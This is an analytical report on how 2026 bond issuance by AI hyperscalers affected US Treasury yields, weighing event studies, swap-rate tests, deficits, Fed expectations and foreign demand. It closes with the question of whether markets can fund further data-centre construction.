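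Temporary selling pressure is a more plausible explanation. On the day of a large sale, banks and hedge funds may short Treasuries to hedge the new bonds, and some buyers sell Treasuries to make room for them. Only a limited number of traders are ready to buy those Treasuries within hours. Over the following days, pension funds and other slower investors notice that Treasuries have become cheaper and buy them, and banks close their hedges as they sell the remaining company bonds.

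Lu and Xia describe the effect of any one deal as modest and refer to recent BIS research that found it to be short-lived. They probably mean Eren (2026), *Building AI on credit*, a BIS bulletin from 27 October on the growing use of long-term debt and off-balance-sheet vehicles to pay for AI infrastructure. Newsroom America's summary doesn't give the title of the BIS research or the number of days the effect lasts.

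How quickly it fades makes a large difference. Suppose half of each rise disappears every five trading days, and a hyperscaler sells bonds every 15 trading days. Just after a deal, the total effect of that deal and all earlier ones would be

3.8 / (1 − 0.5³) ≈ 4.3 basis points

By the day before the next deal, the rise in yields would have fallen to about 0.6 basis points. The total rise would never exceed 4.3 basis points, however many deals the companies did at this pace. If each deal instead left a permanent rise of half a basis point, 14 deals would add 7 basis points. AMRO's single-day averages can't show which is closer to the truth.

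Lu and Xia also looked at *settlement* days, when buyers pay for the bonds and receive them, usually a few days after the sale. Changes in Treasury yields on those days were generally small and not significant. This doesn't prove that the sale had no effect. Even if investors had to sell Treasuries to pay for the bonds, yields could have risen before settlement, because traders know the date in advance. Anyone who expected Treasury prices to fall on Thursday would sell on Monday. The result also doesn't show whether the rise on the announcement day had faded by settlement.

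### Amazon's surprise sale in July

Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds on 7 July 2026, a sale Bank of America called a "surprise". *Amazon's $25 billion 'surprise' bond sale dangled extra yield* (Gerut, 2026) reports the bank's account of the day. Amazon offered 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds. Investors ordered 2.5 times the amount for sale, down from 3.2 times in March. Credit spreads on hyperscaler bonds widened by 6 to 15 basis points. The ten-year Treasury yield rose by 8 basis points, and the bank said the sale had helped to cause that rise.

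Eight basis points is about twice AMRO's average, but a rise that large isn't very unusual. If the standard deviation of daily changes is 6 basis points, the yield rises by 8 or more on about one trading day in 11. "Helped" also allows for other causes, and Gerut doesn't report how much of the rise the bank attributed to Amazon.

The rise in credit spreads is better evidence that the sale mattered. When there is bad news about the economy, spreads usually widen, but Treasury yields fall because investors want safer assets. Good news usually has the opposite effect on both. On 7 July Treasury yields and hyperscaler spreads rose together, as one would expect if investors suddenly had more long-term company debt to hold. An inflation scare could also raise both, but there is no particular reason for one to coincide with Amazon's bond sale.

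The surprise may explain why the reaction was so large. At the Dallas Fed's ratio of 1.2, Amazon's $25 billion of bonds was equivalent to about $30 billion of ten-year Treasuries. The Treasury sells about $45 billion of ten-year notes in an average month, but on a published schedule that lets traders prepare. Traders had to absorb the equivalent of two-thirds of that amount from Amazon at short notice.

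Part of the 8 basis points may also be a reaction to future deals that investors thought more likely after the sale. It brought Amazon's borrowing for the year to $92 billion, more than Alphabet, Meta or Oracle had raised, and Bank of America expected it to make the outlook for AI debt even more uncertain. The bank described investors as "pushing back" but thought the pushback wasn't too significant, because they already expected heavy spending and demand was still robust.

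Amazon's sale falls within the period AMRO studied. If it is one of the 14 deals, leaving it out would lower the average effect from 3.8 to about 3.5 basis points, so AMRO's result wouldn't depend on it. A few such deals could matter more. If yields rose by 8 basis points on three of the 14 days, the average for the other 11 would be only about 2.7 basis points.

### The Dallas Fed's test using swap rates

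An event study can't cover private loans that borrowers convert to a fixed rate with swaps, because nobody announces the swaps. De Vere and colleagues instead looked for signs of them in market prices.

They used two differences between interest rates. The *slope* is the 30-year Treasury yield minus the ten-year yield. The other, called here the *swap gap*, is the 30-year Treasury yield minus the fixed rate on a 30-year swap. More long-term debt of any kind should increase the slope. More government debt should also increase the swap gap, while AI borrowers' swaps should reduce it.

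Many other things affect both differences, so looking at them directly wouldn't reveal much. De Vere and colleagues therefore measured how strongly each one moves with the ten-year term premium, which should rise with the supply of duration whoever creates it. In simplified form:

slope = a + b × term premium

swap gap = c + d × term premium

Suppose b is 0.5 and d is 0.3 in a period when the government supplies nearly all the new duration. A 10 basis point rise in the term premium then goes with a rise of 5 basis points in the slope and 3 in the swap gap. If AI borrowers begin to supply some of the duration through swaps, the slope should still rise by about 5 basis points, but the gap might rise by only 1, which would lower d to 0.1 and leave b at about 0.5.

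The term premium is itself an estimate, so De Vere and colleagues repeated the exercise with three common measures of it. The slope had become more sensitive to all three, while the swap gap had become less sensitive to two and modestly more sensitive to the third. They took the divergence as a sign that duration was coming from outside the Treasury market, as one would expect with AI financing.

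This is suggestive, but one of the three measures doesn't fit. Changes in bank regulation could also produce the pattern. If a new rule lets banks hold more Treasuries with the same capital, Treasuries become more expensive relative to swaps, and the swap gap shrinks without any AI borrowing. The test also can't show how many basis points AI has added to Treasury yields, because b and d measure how prices move together, not how much debt moved them.

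De Vere and colleagues published the result in February 2026, before most of the year's borrowing. Repeating the analysis with autumn data would be a useful check, since d should have fallen further if AI borrowing was the cause. Another check would be to combine the analysis with AMRO's method and see whether the swap gap shrinks on days when hyperscalers announce bond sales.

Lloyds, the British bank, found that changes in hyperscalers' credit spreads probably come before changes in long-dated real yields over horizons of 20 days or more, according to Pound Sterling Live. This would fit selling that spreads slowly from company bonds to government bonds, which AMRO's study would miss because it looks at a shorter period. But two series that both rise for several months will often seem to lead or follow each other, especially if an analyst can choose the number of days. News about AI spending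 could also affect company bonds first and Treasuries later, without the change in one causing the change in the other.

### Why yields fell around new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that Treasury yields *fall* around major AI model releases. It studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields at some maturities fell by an average of more than 10 basis points from their level 30 days before the release, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries fell too.

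Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to separate encouraging releases from disappointing ones. They checked whether the typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later around each release. Yields fell mainly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, and did not rise around the others.

This is surprising, because faster growth should raise real yields. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them more. In the simplest model of this kind,

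change in real yield = risk aversion × change in expected consumption growth

Assuming a risk aversion of two, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected annual growth, which would lower yields by about 10 basis points. The same fall in yields could reflect a drop of 0.098 percentage points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or the end of scarcity. Money would be worth nothing to investors after either outcome, so a lower probability makes long-term bonds more attractive.

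Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which investors become more optimistic about growth. AI might increase the wealth of rich households, who save much of what they gain and buy more safe assets. It might also improve the government's finances and make Treasuries safer. They can't tell which explanation is right. They mention a 2026 study by Björkegren that found yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of *open-weight* ones, which anyone can download and run. That would fit the wealth explanation if closed models leave more of the profits with a few owners, though other explanations are possible.

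This is compatible with AMRO's result, because good news about AI could lower Treasury yields while bond sales to fund data centres raise them. The release of a new model gives investors news about what AI may do to the economy, but it doesn't require them to hold more bonds. Hyperscaler borrowing was also small for most of the period that Andrews and Farboodi studied.

Another difference between the studies is that AMRO measured changes over one day, while Andrews and Farboodi followed yields for weeks before and after each release. Their thirty six-week periods add up to 180 weeks, but their sample covers only about 160, so many of the periods overlap. They used regressions to account for this and checked that the result did not depend on any three releases. They also compared the falls in yields with changes around randomly chosen dates. Even so, other news is more likely to affect yields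 over a longer period.

In AMRO's study, real yields may have risen 3.1 basis points because investors took bond announcements as a sign that AI is progressing quickly. But real yields fell around new models, which are more direct evidence of progress. If signs of progress also lower real yields when they come from bond announcements, optimism about AI is unlikely to explain the rise, and the supply of long-term debt becomes a more likely cause.

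## How much of the 2026 rise in yields comes from AI borrowing?

The ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 85 basis points between 2 January and 4 December 2026. AMRO's event study can't show how much of that increase came from AI borrowing, because the rise in yields after each bond sale probably faded. Analysts who have tried to explain the whole year's increase have mostly compared the amount of AI debt with the amount of government debt, or looked at which yields rose and when.

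The size of the rise depends on the starting date. The ten-year Treasury yield averaged 4.3% in 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *By the Numbers* (2026), and began 2026 slightly lower, at 4.19%. It then fell further. Asia Times put it near 4.5% in late May, after the 51-basis-point rise that PIMCO measured from 27 February, so it must have been around 4.0% just before the conflict with Iran. It rose more than a full percentage point from that low to 4 December. Alphabet sold its 100-year bond in February, so at least one hyperscaler was already borrowing for the very long term while Treasury yields were falling.

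### The case for a large role

On 16 September the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate to a range of 3.75% to 4%. A reporter asked Warsh why the ten-year yield had risen to 5%, and he gave three reasons, according to Roytburg. One was the hyperscalers' fundraising, which he said "partly explains the increase in yields". The others were a stronger economy and the war with Iran, which had raised the prices of crude oil and refined fuels such as diesel.

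Warsh didn't say how much each cause contributed, and he said the list wasn't complete. He left out the federal deficit, which Roytburg describes as the explanation most bond investors give. But Warsh believes the Fed should leave fiscal policy to Congress, so this omission doesn't show that he thinks deficits are harmless. His "stronger economy" may also include AI, since his prepared remarks that day cited fast productivity growth and strong business investment.

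According to Ma, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described company borrowing as "almost yield-agnostic" because AI companies expect such high returns that they hardly care what interest rate they pay. This would strengthen the argument that Yardeni calls crowding out and Jurrien Timmer of the asset manager Fidelity calls "reverse crowding out". Suppose borrowers want to sell $200 billion more bonds in a year than investors want to buy. If each rise of 10 basis points in yields leads investors to buy another $30 billion and borrowers to put off $20 billion, yields have to rise by 40 basis points. If borrowers won't put off anything, yields have to rise by about 67 basis points. The federal government also doesn't borrow less when yields rise, so investors, households and ordinary companies have to make most of the adjustment.

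Figures from two banks suggest a large effect. Mark (2026), in *AI borrowing is getting so big it's pushing Treasury yields higher*, reports Nomura's estimate that technology companies' borrowing equals 25% of the Treasury's bond issuance, five times more than the year before. The article also reports Bank of America's estimate that AI borrowing has raised the ten-year yield by about 0.3 percentage points. That would be more than half of the yield's rise between January and mid-August, which was roughly 0.55 percentage points.

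However, Mark first describes Bank of America's figure as the effect of AI borrowing, and later in his post as the effect of all corporate bond issuance, including AI borrowing. The second description is more specific and seems more likely to be right. BNY found that hyperscalers sold just over 12% of investment-grade bonds in 2026, and 12% of 30 basis points is only about 4 basis points. Their bonds run for longer than most, which might double their share to 7 or 8 basis points. Their share would be even larger if Bank of America measured only the effect of the *increase* in issuance since 2025, because they account for so much of that increase.

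Mark's post links to a Bloomberg story of 17 August, which National Mortgage News republished as *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026). Bloomberg reports that many investors and analysts agree that AI borrowing plays "a growing role", which is a more cautious summary than Mark's.

According to Asia Times, the market's measure of expected inflation for the five years starting in 2031 was still only about 2.2% in late May, which supports Jonathan Hill's point that expected inflation had stayed contained. Pound Sterling Live reported that Goldman Sachs' trading desk also concluded in August that rates were "increasingly a supply problem", but the desk blamed government deficits and AI spending together. Low expected inflation is a good reason to doubt that inflation fears alone explain the rise, but a larger deficit or a higher expected Fed rate would also raise yields without raising expected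 inflation.

Torsten Sløk has mainly shown how much AI debt may be coming. In January he projected that Amazon would be among the three largest issuers in the investment-grade index, which implies that index funds will have to keep buying its bonds. *Europe Is Financing the US AI Buildout*, published by his firm, Apollo, counted $48 billion of hyperscaler bonds in European currencies, more than triple the total for 2025. These bonds put less pressure on Treasuries than dollar bonds would, because they don't compete directly for investors who want dollar debt.

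### The case for a small role

In August, Sløk was the guest on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* Co-host Sebastian Mallaby asked how a few hundred billion dollars of AI debt could upset a Treasury market of almost $32 trillion. The other co-host, Rebecca Patterson, replied that AI borrowing had arrived when the market was already strained by inflation, strong growth and deficits.

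FT Alphaville also concluded, on 24 September, that hyperscalers hadn't sold enough bonds to explain such a large rise in Treasury yields. Its evidence was that the Treasury market was still growing faster than the corporate bond market, despite the new company debt. ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, which summarised the article, agreed with its conclusion.

This is good evidence against the idea that companies are taking over the bond market, but weaker evidence about interest-rate risk. The Treasury can fund a larger deficit with short-term bills, which carry almost none of that risk. If it sells $300 billion of three-month bills while hyperscalers sell $150 billion of 30-year bonds, Treasury debt grows by twice as much as hyperscaler debt, but nearly all the new interest-rate risk comes from the hyperscalers.

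TwentyFour Asset Management also thinks hyperscaler borrowing adds to the pressure on long-term yields but isn't the source of it. In late summer, when the 30-year yield had risen by about 40 basis points since January, the firm blamed deficits of more than 6% of GDP, the loss of Japanese buyers, and investors' weaker confidence that the Fed would act against inflation. It didn't estimate how much each had contributed. In June, BNN Bloomberg likewise ranked Fed policy, inflation, deficits and global demand for safe assets above AI. MSCI's argument that wider spreads make hyperscaler bonds compete less with Treasuries also supports this view.

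Of these firms, only PIMCO estimates how much each component of yields contributed to the rise. Using a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco model, it attributes 38 basis points of the spring rise to expected short-term rates and 13 to the term premium. Even if AI borrowing had caused the whole increase in the term premium, which is unlikely in a year of war and growing deficits, it would account for only about a quarter of the spring rise.

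Other models of the term premium can give different splits. PIMCO also treats rate expectations as separate from AI. If investors expected higher Fed rates partly because data centre construction was adding to inflation, some of the 38 basis points came from AI, though not from AI companies' bonds.

PIMCO's other evidence is less convincing. The average duration of two large bond indices was well below its peak after the pandemic, and PIMCO infers that the market had not yet absorbed a large supply of long-term debt. But average duration can fall while total interest-rate risk rises. If an index grows from $10 trillion to $11 trillion and its average duration falls from 6.2 to 6, investors hold about 6% more interest-rate risk.

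PIMCO's analysis also ends in May, and the ten-year yield rose about another 60 basis points by mid-October. For part of that time, yields moved as they would if investors had too many long bonds to hold. Goldman noted in August that short-term bonds had done better than long-term ones as economic data weakened. But the ten-year yield rose only from about 4.5% in late May to a high of about 4.75% on 18 August, so bond supply added at most about 25 basis points over that period, and government borrowing must have contributed to the increase. From early August to the start of October, the two-year yield rose nearly as much as the ten-year, which again points to the Fed.

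### Oil, the Fed, deficits and foreign buyers

Ten-year government yields rose almost everywhere in 2026, according to Yardeni QuickTakes' *AI-Led Economic Boom Driving Yields Higher In US*. Yardeni's firm supports the crowding-out argument, but here it also blames the war for higher oil prices and defence spending, and notes that central banks in many countries were moving towards higher rates. A worldwide rise suggests shared causes. AI borrowing could still be one of them, because Duarte and Umar found that changes in the supply of Treasuries also affect foreign yields. But Japan's yields rose fastest among developed economies, and the Bank of Japan's effort to support the yen explains that better than borrowing for American data centres does.

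#### Expected Fed rates

In February, CBO expected the Fed to cut its rate during 2026 because of risks to the labour market. It forecast an average of 3.5% for the year and 3.4% after that. Instead, the Fed voted 9 to 3 in July to keep its range at 3.5% to 3.75% (Warsh, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026), and raised it in September.

By 1 October the two-year Treasury yield was about 4.8%. If that was roughly the average short-term rate investors expected over the next two years, it was 1.4 percentage points higher than CBO had forecast. The effect on the ten-year yield depends on how long investors thought the higher rates would last:

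two years: (2 × 140) / 10 = 28 basis points

five years: (5 × 140) / 10 = 70 basis points

CBO's forecast isn't the same as what investors expected in January, but its 4.1% forecast for the ten-year yield was close to the market yield then. In Vayanos and Vila's model, long-term yields only partly follow expected rates, which would cut both figures by about half or more. Still, a change in expected Fed rates could explain a large part of the year's rise without any AI bonds.

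Yields may depend on uncertainty about the Fed as well as on the level of its rate. Warsh opposes forward guidance, the practice of telling investors what the Fed expects to do. Mark Cabana, a strategist at Bank of America, said in Axios' *What rising Treasury yields are telling us* (2026) that "uncertainty is the larger driver" of yields. Goldman Sachs analysts thought that the Fed's July meeting had made it harder to predict how the Fed would respond to the economy, and that volatility had spread to longer maturities.

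The size of this effect is plausible. In the earlier example from Vayanos and Vila's model, making the short-term rate 20% more volatile added 26 basis points to the ten-year premium, while giving arbitrageurs 5% more interest-rate risk added 3 basis points. But Cabana's view is hard to reconcile with his bank's estimate, from the same month, that corporate bonds had added 0.3 percentage points to yields. If uncertainty had added more than that, the two together would exceed the total rise since January, leaving nothing for oil or deficits to explain unless something else was pulling yields down.

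#### Deficits

The federal government borrowed $2.0 trillion in the first 11 months of the 2026 fiscal year, according to *CBO Estimates $2.0 Trillion Deficit for First 11 Months of FY 2026* (2026) by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for smaller deficits. That was more than it borrowed in all of the previous fiscal year, and more than ten times what hyperscalers raised in dollar bonds from January to September.

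Deficits explain the *level* of yields better than the rise. When CBO forecast a ten-year yield of 4.1% in February, it already expected a deficit of $1.9 trillion. In August it raised its deficit forecast to $2.1 trillion, an increase that *Trump's $200 billion tariff hit swells budget deficit to $2.1 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) links to tariffs. Only the extra $200 billion was new, and it was roughly as much as the hyperscalers' dollar borrowing for the year. Investors would care more about it if they expected the same shortfall every year, which would add $2 trillion to the debt over a decade. They may also have become less willing to finance the deficits they already knew about.

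#### Foreign buyers

Private foreign investors bought $232 billion less in Treasury notes and bonds in the year to June 2026 than in the year before. That drop is larger than the $160 billion of dollar bonds that hyperscalers sold in the first nine months of 2026. When a foreign investor stops buying 30-year Treasuries, other investors have to buy them, which has much the same effect on yields as the sale of a new 30-year bond.

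Foreign governments and central banks have also been reducing their Treasury holdings, as the New York Fed's custody figures show. They tend to own shorter-term Treasuries than insurers do, so each dollar they withdraw probably affects long-term yields less than a dollar withdrawn by insurers. Some of the money that private foreign investors moved out of Treasuries went into US shares because of the AI boom, so the boom itself explains part of the weaker foreign demand.

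### Why comparisons with Treasury supply range from an eighth to a half

Analysts often compare AI debt with the Treasury's own borrowing, and their figures seem to disagree. The table shows what each one compares.

| Share | AI debt counted | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About an eighth | Forecast AI-related investment-grade bonds in 2026, in ten-year equivalents | All Treasury issuance in the year, in ten-year equivalents | De Vere and colleagues |
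| About 15% | AI-related issuance, by duration | All Treasury issuance, by duration | Ramaswamy, in BNN Bloomberg |
| A fifth | Dollar bonds of five hyperscalers, January to September, in dollars | Treasury sales of ten-, 20- and 30-year securities, in dollars | AMRO, in Newsroom America |
| A quarter | Technology companies' borrowing | Treasury "bonds", with no maturities given | Nomura, in Mark |
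| About half | Increase in hyperscalers' supply of duration since 2025 | Increase in the gross supply of duration since 2025 | FT Alphaville, in ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS |

The figures from AMRO and the Dallas Fed are easy to reconcile. If $360 billion in ten-year equivalents is an eighth of the Treasury's supply, as De Vere and colleagues calculated, the Treasury supplies about $2.9 trillion a year, or $2.2 trillion in nine months. The hyperscalers' $160 billion of bonds comes to about $192 billion at the same ratio of 1.2. Their share is then

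$192 billion / $2.2 trillion ≈ 9%

The "one-fifth" that Newsroom America reports is higher because AMRO leaves out the Treasury's two- to seven-year notes. Each carries less interest-rate risk than a ten-year note, but the Treasury sells many of them. The Dallas Fed's share is a little above 9% because it counts more AI borrowers.

FT Alphaville's figure looks so different because it measures the hyperscalers' share of the increase in duration supply, not of the total. Suppose the total rises from $4.0 trillion to $4.3 trillion in ten-year equivalents, and the hyperscalers' part rises from $50 billion to $200 billion. They account for half of the increase but less than 5% of the total. When the Treasury's sales are steady, even a small rise in hyperscaler supply can be half of the total increase. The Treasury's 30-year auction was $25 billion in November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026.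 So FT Alphaville could find that hyperscalers supplied half the increase and still conclude that they weren't the main reason for higher yields.

In Vayanos and Vila's model, the premium depends on all the interest-rate risk that arbitrageurs hold, including risk from old bonds, and none of these comparisons uses that total. The $32 trillion of Treasuries have an average maturity of about six years, so they equal roughly $21 trillion in ten-year equivalents. The hyperscalers' $192 billion would add less than 1% to that. But pension funds, central banks and other investors keep many of those Treasuries whatever happens to yields. If arbitrageurs hold only a fifth of the risk and have to take on all the new debt, their risk rises by about 4.6%. In the earlier example, which began with a ten-year premium of 0.60 percentage points, this would add just under 3 basis points.

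### A rough estimate

CBO's rule is that long-run interest rates rise by an average of 2 basis points for each percentage-point increase in the projected ratio of federal debt to GDP (Schafer 2024, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Debt and Long-Term Interest Rates*). Applying this rule to AI debt gives a rough estimate of how AI debt affects Treasury yields. The calculation below is this report's own, not a CBO forecast.

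The hyperscalers sold about $210 billion of dollar bonds by early November. Four of them have to repay about $15 billion in 2027, and assuming similar repayments in 2026 leaves $195 billion of net borrowing. CBO's February forecast of a $1.9 trillion deficit, equal to 5.8% of GDP, implies that GDP is about $32.5 trillion. The estimate is then

$195 billion / $32.5 trillion = 0.6% of GDP

0.6 × 2 = 1.2 basis points

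This is less than 2% of the 85-basis-point rise.

Other economists have found larger effects of federal debt. Plante, Richter and Zubairy, in an article for the Dallas Fed, estimate 3 basis points per percentage point of GDP. Mercatus Center's *Why Are Interest Rates So High?* argues that CBO's rule is too low, because studies over the past 20 years have usually found 3 to 5. In *The Causal Effect of Debt on Interest Rates*, Bhatt, Diercks and colleagues (2026) studied a natural experiment in which investors came to expect a debt-financed stimulus. They found an effect of 2 to 3 basis points on the ten-year term premium and another 1 to 2 on the *neutral rate*, the short-term rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Vayanos and Vila's estimate for central bank purchases works out at 2 to 2.5 basis points per percentage point of GDP, close to CBO's rule.

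The table below uses 2 and 5 basis points as the lower and upper figures. It also includes a much wider measure of AI debt. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that a Federal Reserve measure had passed $680 billion by late November. This is a gross figure, so the table overstates the effect by treating it as if none of it replaced old debt.

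| Debt counted | Share of GDP | Effect at 2 basis points | Effect at 5 basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' net dollar bonds, $195bn | 0.6% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Wider AI debt, $680bn | 2.1% | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| Increase of $1tn in the AI debt that investors expect | 3.1% | 6.2 | 15.4 |

Hyperscaler bonds also carry about twice as much interest-rate risk per dollar as the average Treasury. Doubling the first row to allow for this gives a range of about 2 to 6 basis points, or at most 7% of the year's rise. The wider total includes loans and shorter bonds, so it needs a smaller adjustment, if any.

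The last row is there because CBO's rule applies to *projected* debt. Investors in 2026 may have raised yields because of bonds they expected companies to sell in 2028. But only a change in expectations can explain a change in yields, and investors already expected a lot of borrowing when the year began. In February, De Vere and colleagues cited forecasts of $3 trillion to $5 trillion of data centre investment over three to five years. The JPMorgan forecast Mark quotes in August was not much higher, at $5.5 trillion through 2030. The $1 trillion in the table is a guess at how much investors raised their forecasts of AI debt during the year.

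The calculation assumes that a dollar of company debt affects Treasury yields as much as a dollar of federal debt. This probably makes the estimate too high, because credit spreads on hyperscaler bonds widened, which suggests that part of the borrowing's effect was on company yields instead. But the rule describes an average effect over many years, so it leaves out the temporary strain when a company sells $25 billion of bonds in a day. It also leaves out private loans that borrowers swap into fixed rates, unless the wider total already counts them.

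By this method, federal borrowing doesn't explain much of the rise either. CBO's extra $200 billion for the 2026 deficit adds about 1 basis point to yields, or about 12 if it recurs every year for ten years. Either the rule understates the effect of borrowing in a year like 2026, or most of the rise came from something other than the amount of debt. The change in expected Fed rates is a good reason to prefer the second explanation, but because investors already have to absorb $2 trillion of federal debt, yields could react more strongly to new bonds than they did in the past.

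Under CBO's rule, a 30 basis point rise, Bank of America's figure, would require investors to have raised their forecasts of company debt by 15% of GDP, or almost $5 trillion. At 5 basis points per percentage point of GDP, the strongest effect in the table, the increase would be about $2 trillion. An increase of $2 trillion is possible if investors came to believe during 2026 that companies would pay for most of the next few years' construction with debt, but it requires both a large change in forecasts and that strongest effect.

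Higher yields also increase the government's interest bill, which adds to its debt and may raise yields again. CBO estimates that a 10-basis-point increase lasting a decade would cost the government $379 billion, according to Axios' *The great rate reset* (2026). That is a little over 1% of today's GDP, so under CBO's rule the initial increase would eventually raise yields by another 2 basis points. This feedback makes the effect of AI debt on yields somewhat larger, but mostly years after 2026.

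AI construction may have affected yields more than the bonds that helped pay for it. TwentyFour expected hyperscalers to spend over $750 billion in 2026, about 2.3% of GDP, and much of that came from their own cash. In an August speech published by the Federal Reserve, Warsh said the potential for much faster growth was increasing and cited AI as the clearest example of change. If AI investment and hopes for growth caused even a quarter of the 38 basis points that PIMCO attributed to expected Fed rates, they added nearly 10 basis points to yields by the end of May.

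## Can markets supply the money for the next phase of building?

Until 2026 the hyperscalers paid for most of their data centres with cash from their existing businesses. In his November column, Waters argued that this had reached a turning point. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together spent $33 billion more in the latest quarter than their operations brought in, a larger shortfall than expected. They were also selling more debt and shares, including $95 billion of shares at Meta. Still, they were on course to invest over $800 billion in 2026, and several planned to spend more in 2027.

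The $33 billion fits the companies' own results. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about $46 billion more than they took in during the third quarter, so Microsoft and Oracle must have had about $13 billion left over between them, presumably because of Microsoft.

Waters describes this as the first time the five companies' combined cash flow turned negative. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, puts a similar milestone a year earlier, reporting that the largest US technology firms first invested more than they earned from operations in the third quarter of 2025. The two sources may be measuring different things. Companies subtract depreciation when they calculate profit, so rising investment usually overtakes operating profit before it overtakes operating cash flow. Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia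 Business School, supports Waters on cash flow. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), he expects 2026 to be the first year in which the five companies' capital spending exceeds their cash flow.

Meta's $95 billion share sale is much larger than its third-quarter cash shortfall of $2.1 billion, and would pay for about two-thirds of the capital spending it planned for 2026. Borrowing $95 billion at the 7.35% Meta pays on its notes due in 2046 would cost about $7 billion a year in interest. Meta never has to repay the shareholders, but they get a share of all its future profits. The sale also puts less pressure on Treasury yields than a bond sale would, because shares have no fixed payments and don't add to the supply of duration.

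### The case that money will run short

The pessimists Waters describes worry about the amount of debt and how fragile some of the financing is. He cites a forecast by Tunguz, a venture capitalist at Theory Ventures, that AI infrastructure will cost about $5 trillion by the end of 2030, with perhaps $4 trillion of it borrowed. Tunguz compares the debt with the $4.4 trillion market for US municipal bonds, which states and cities have used for decades to pay for roads, bridges and water systems.

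Higher interest rates make the debt more expensive. Pessimists also point to *circular financing*, in which companies invest in their own customers. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends the money renting the cloud company's servers, the cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue even though no outside customer has paid anything. If the developer then fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and a large customer.

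AI may also damage the older businesses that lenders are counting on. Growth in Google's advertising revenue slowed in 2026, and in October a Google executive said that its new AI search earned less from advertising than ordinary search. Alphabet lost a record $500 billion of market value in one day, according to Waters. Investors who buy Alphabet's 40-year bonds are relying partly on search advertising revenue for repayment.

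The largest estimate in Waters's column is Van Nieuwerburgh's. He expects US building to cost an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, or $10.3 trillion in total. A data centre campus that uses one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, and he expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032:

183 × $41 billion ≈ $7.5 trillion

The remaining $2.8 trillion comes from rising costs and from work on another 118 gigawatts that companies will finish after 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that costs rise by 4% a year, according to 许's account of a podcast interview with him, *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*. By his figures, railway building averaged about 2.2% of GDP between 1870 and 1890.

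The 3.6% depends heavily on how many of their planned data centres companies build. In a March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated only $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP a year. He warned that shortages of chips and power could prevent some of the building. His estimate is better read as the cost of carrying out the plans than as a forecast of what investors will pay.

*AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026) reports that the infrastructure would have to bring in $3.7 trillion a year within six years to earn investors a 10% return. Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters he expected overbuilding "sooner or later", followed by a collapse in prices, as in other property booms.

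Tunguz sets a lower bar by asking only what would satisfy lenders. Interest on $4 trillion at 6.5% to 7.5% is $260 billion to $300 billion a year. Cautious lenders want operating profit of about three times the interest, or $800 billion to $900 billion. If 60% to 70% of revenue from AI services is profit, that requires revenue of $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Tunguz puts AI data centre revenue at $100 billion to $200 billion a year in mid-2026, so it would have to grow by about 55% a year to reach that level in five years.

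This calculation is too strict for a company like Microsoft, which can also pay interest out of its other businesses, and too lenient for a company that only rents out AI chips, because it leaves out repaying the debt itself. If the owners had to repay the $4 trillion evenly over 15 years, they would need another $267 billion a year.

### The case that AI can pay for its own construction

Optimists point to fast revenue growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew more than fivefold in about five months, from roughly $9 billion to over $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Tunguz puts annual growth in the big cloud businesses at 82% for Google, 43% for Microsoft and 37% for Amazon. Only Google's exceeds the 55% his calculation requires, although the AI part of each business is probably growing faster than the rest.

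Companies at each stage of the supply chain also report high *gross margins*, the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of what they sell. Waters gives three examples. Nvidia's gross margin is 75%. SpaceX, which buys Nvidia's chips for its data centres, reports 65% for its AI division. Anthropic, which rents computing power from SpaceX, reports 85% on its AI services. If these companies reinvest the money, they need less from outside investors.

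However, gross margin usually leaves out the cost of research, including the computing power a developer uses to train its next model. A developer can therefore keep 85% of its revenue after direct costs and still lose money. The margins also depend on a shortage of chips and data centres, which keeps prices high. Waters warns that prices could fall quickly once supply catches up.

SpaceX says its investments in data centres pay for themselves in less than a year. This can be consistent with the hyperscalers' growing shortfalls, because a company can earn excellent returns and still run out of cash if it grows fast enough. If it invests $100 million this year and gets it all back next year, when it wants to invest $200 million, it is $100 million short. The hyperscalers roughly doubled their capital spending in 2026, from a little over $400 billion to more than $800 billion, and their data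 centres probably take longer than a year to pay for themselves.

Lenders have less reason than shareholders to value fast growth. If AI profits are twice as high as expected, shareholders get the extra money and bondholders still get only their interest. If profits disappoint, both can lose. This may be one reason why share prices in January had run far ahead of what debt prices implied, a gap that Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) noted in *Financing the AI boom*. They thought that the risks to financial stability were moderate, but that the boom could continue only if AI companies met high earnings expectations.

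### How large is the gap?

The forecasts cover different companies and periods, and only some include an estimate of how much outside funding the companies need. Goldman Sachs adds up planned capital spending at the large technology companies. Morgan Stanley starts from the computing capacity hyperscalers need.

| Forecast | What it covers | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.3tn | Data centres, chips and power in the US | 2025–2032 | Van Nieuwerburgh |
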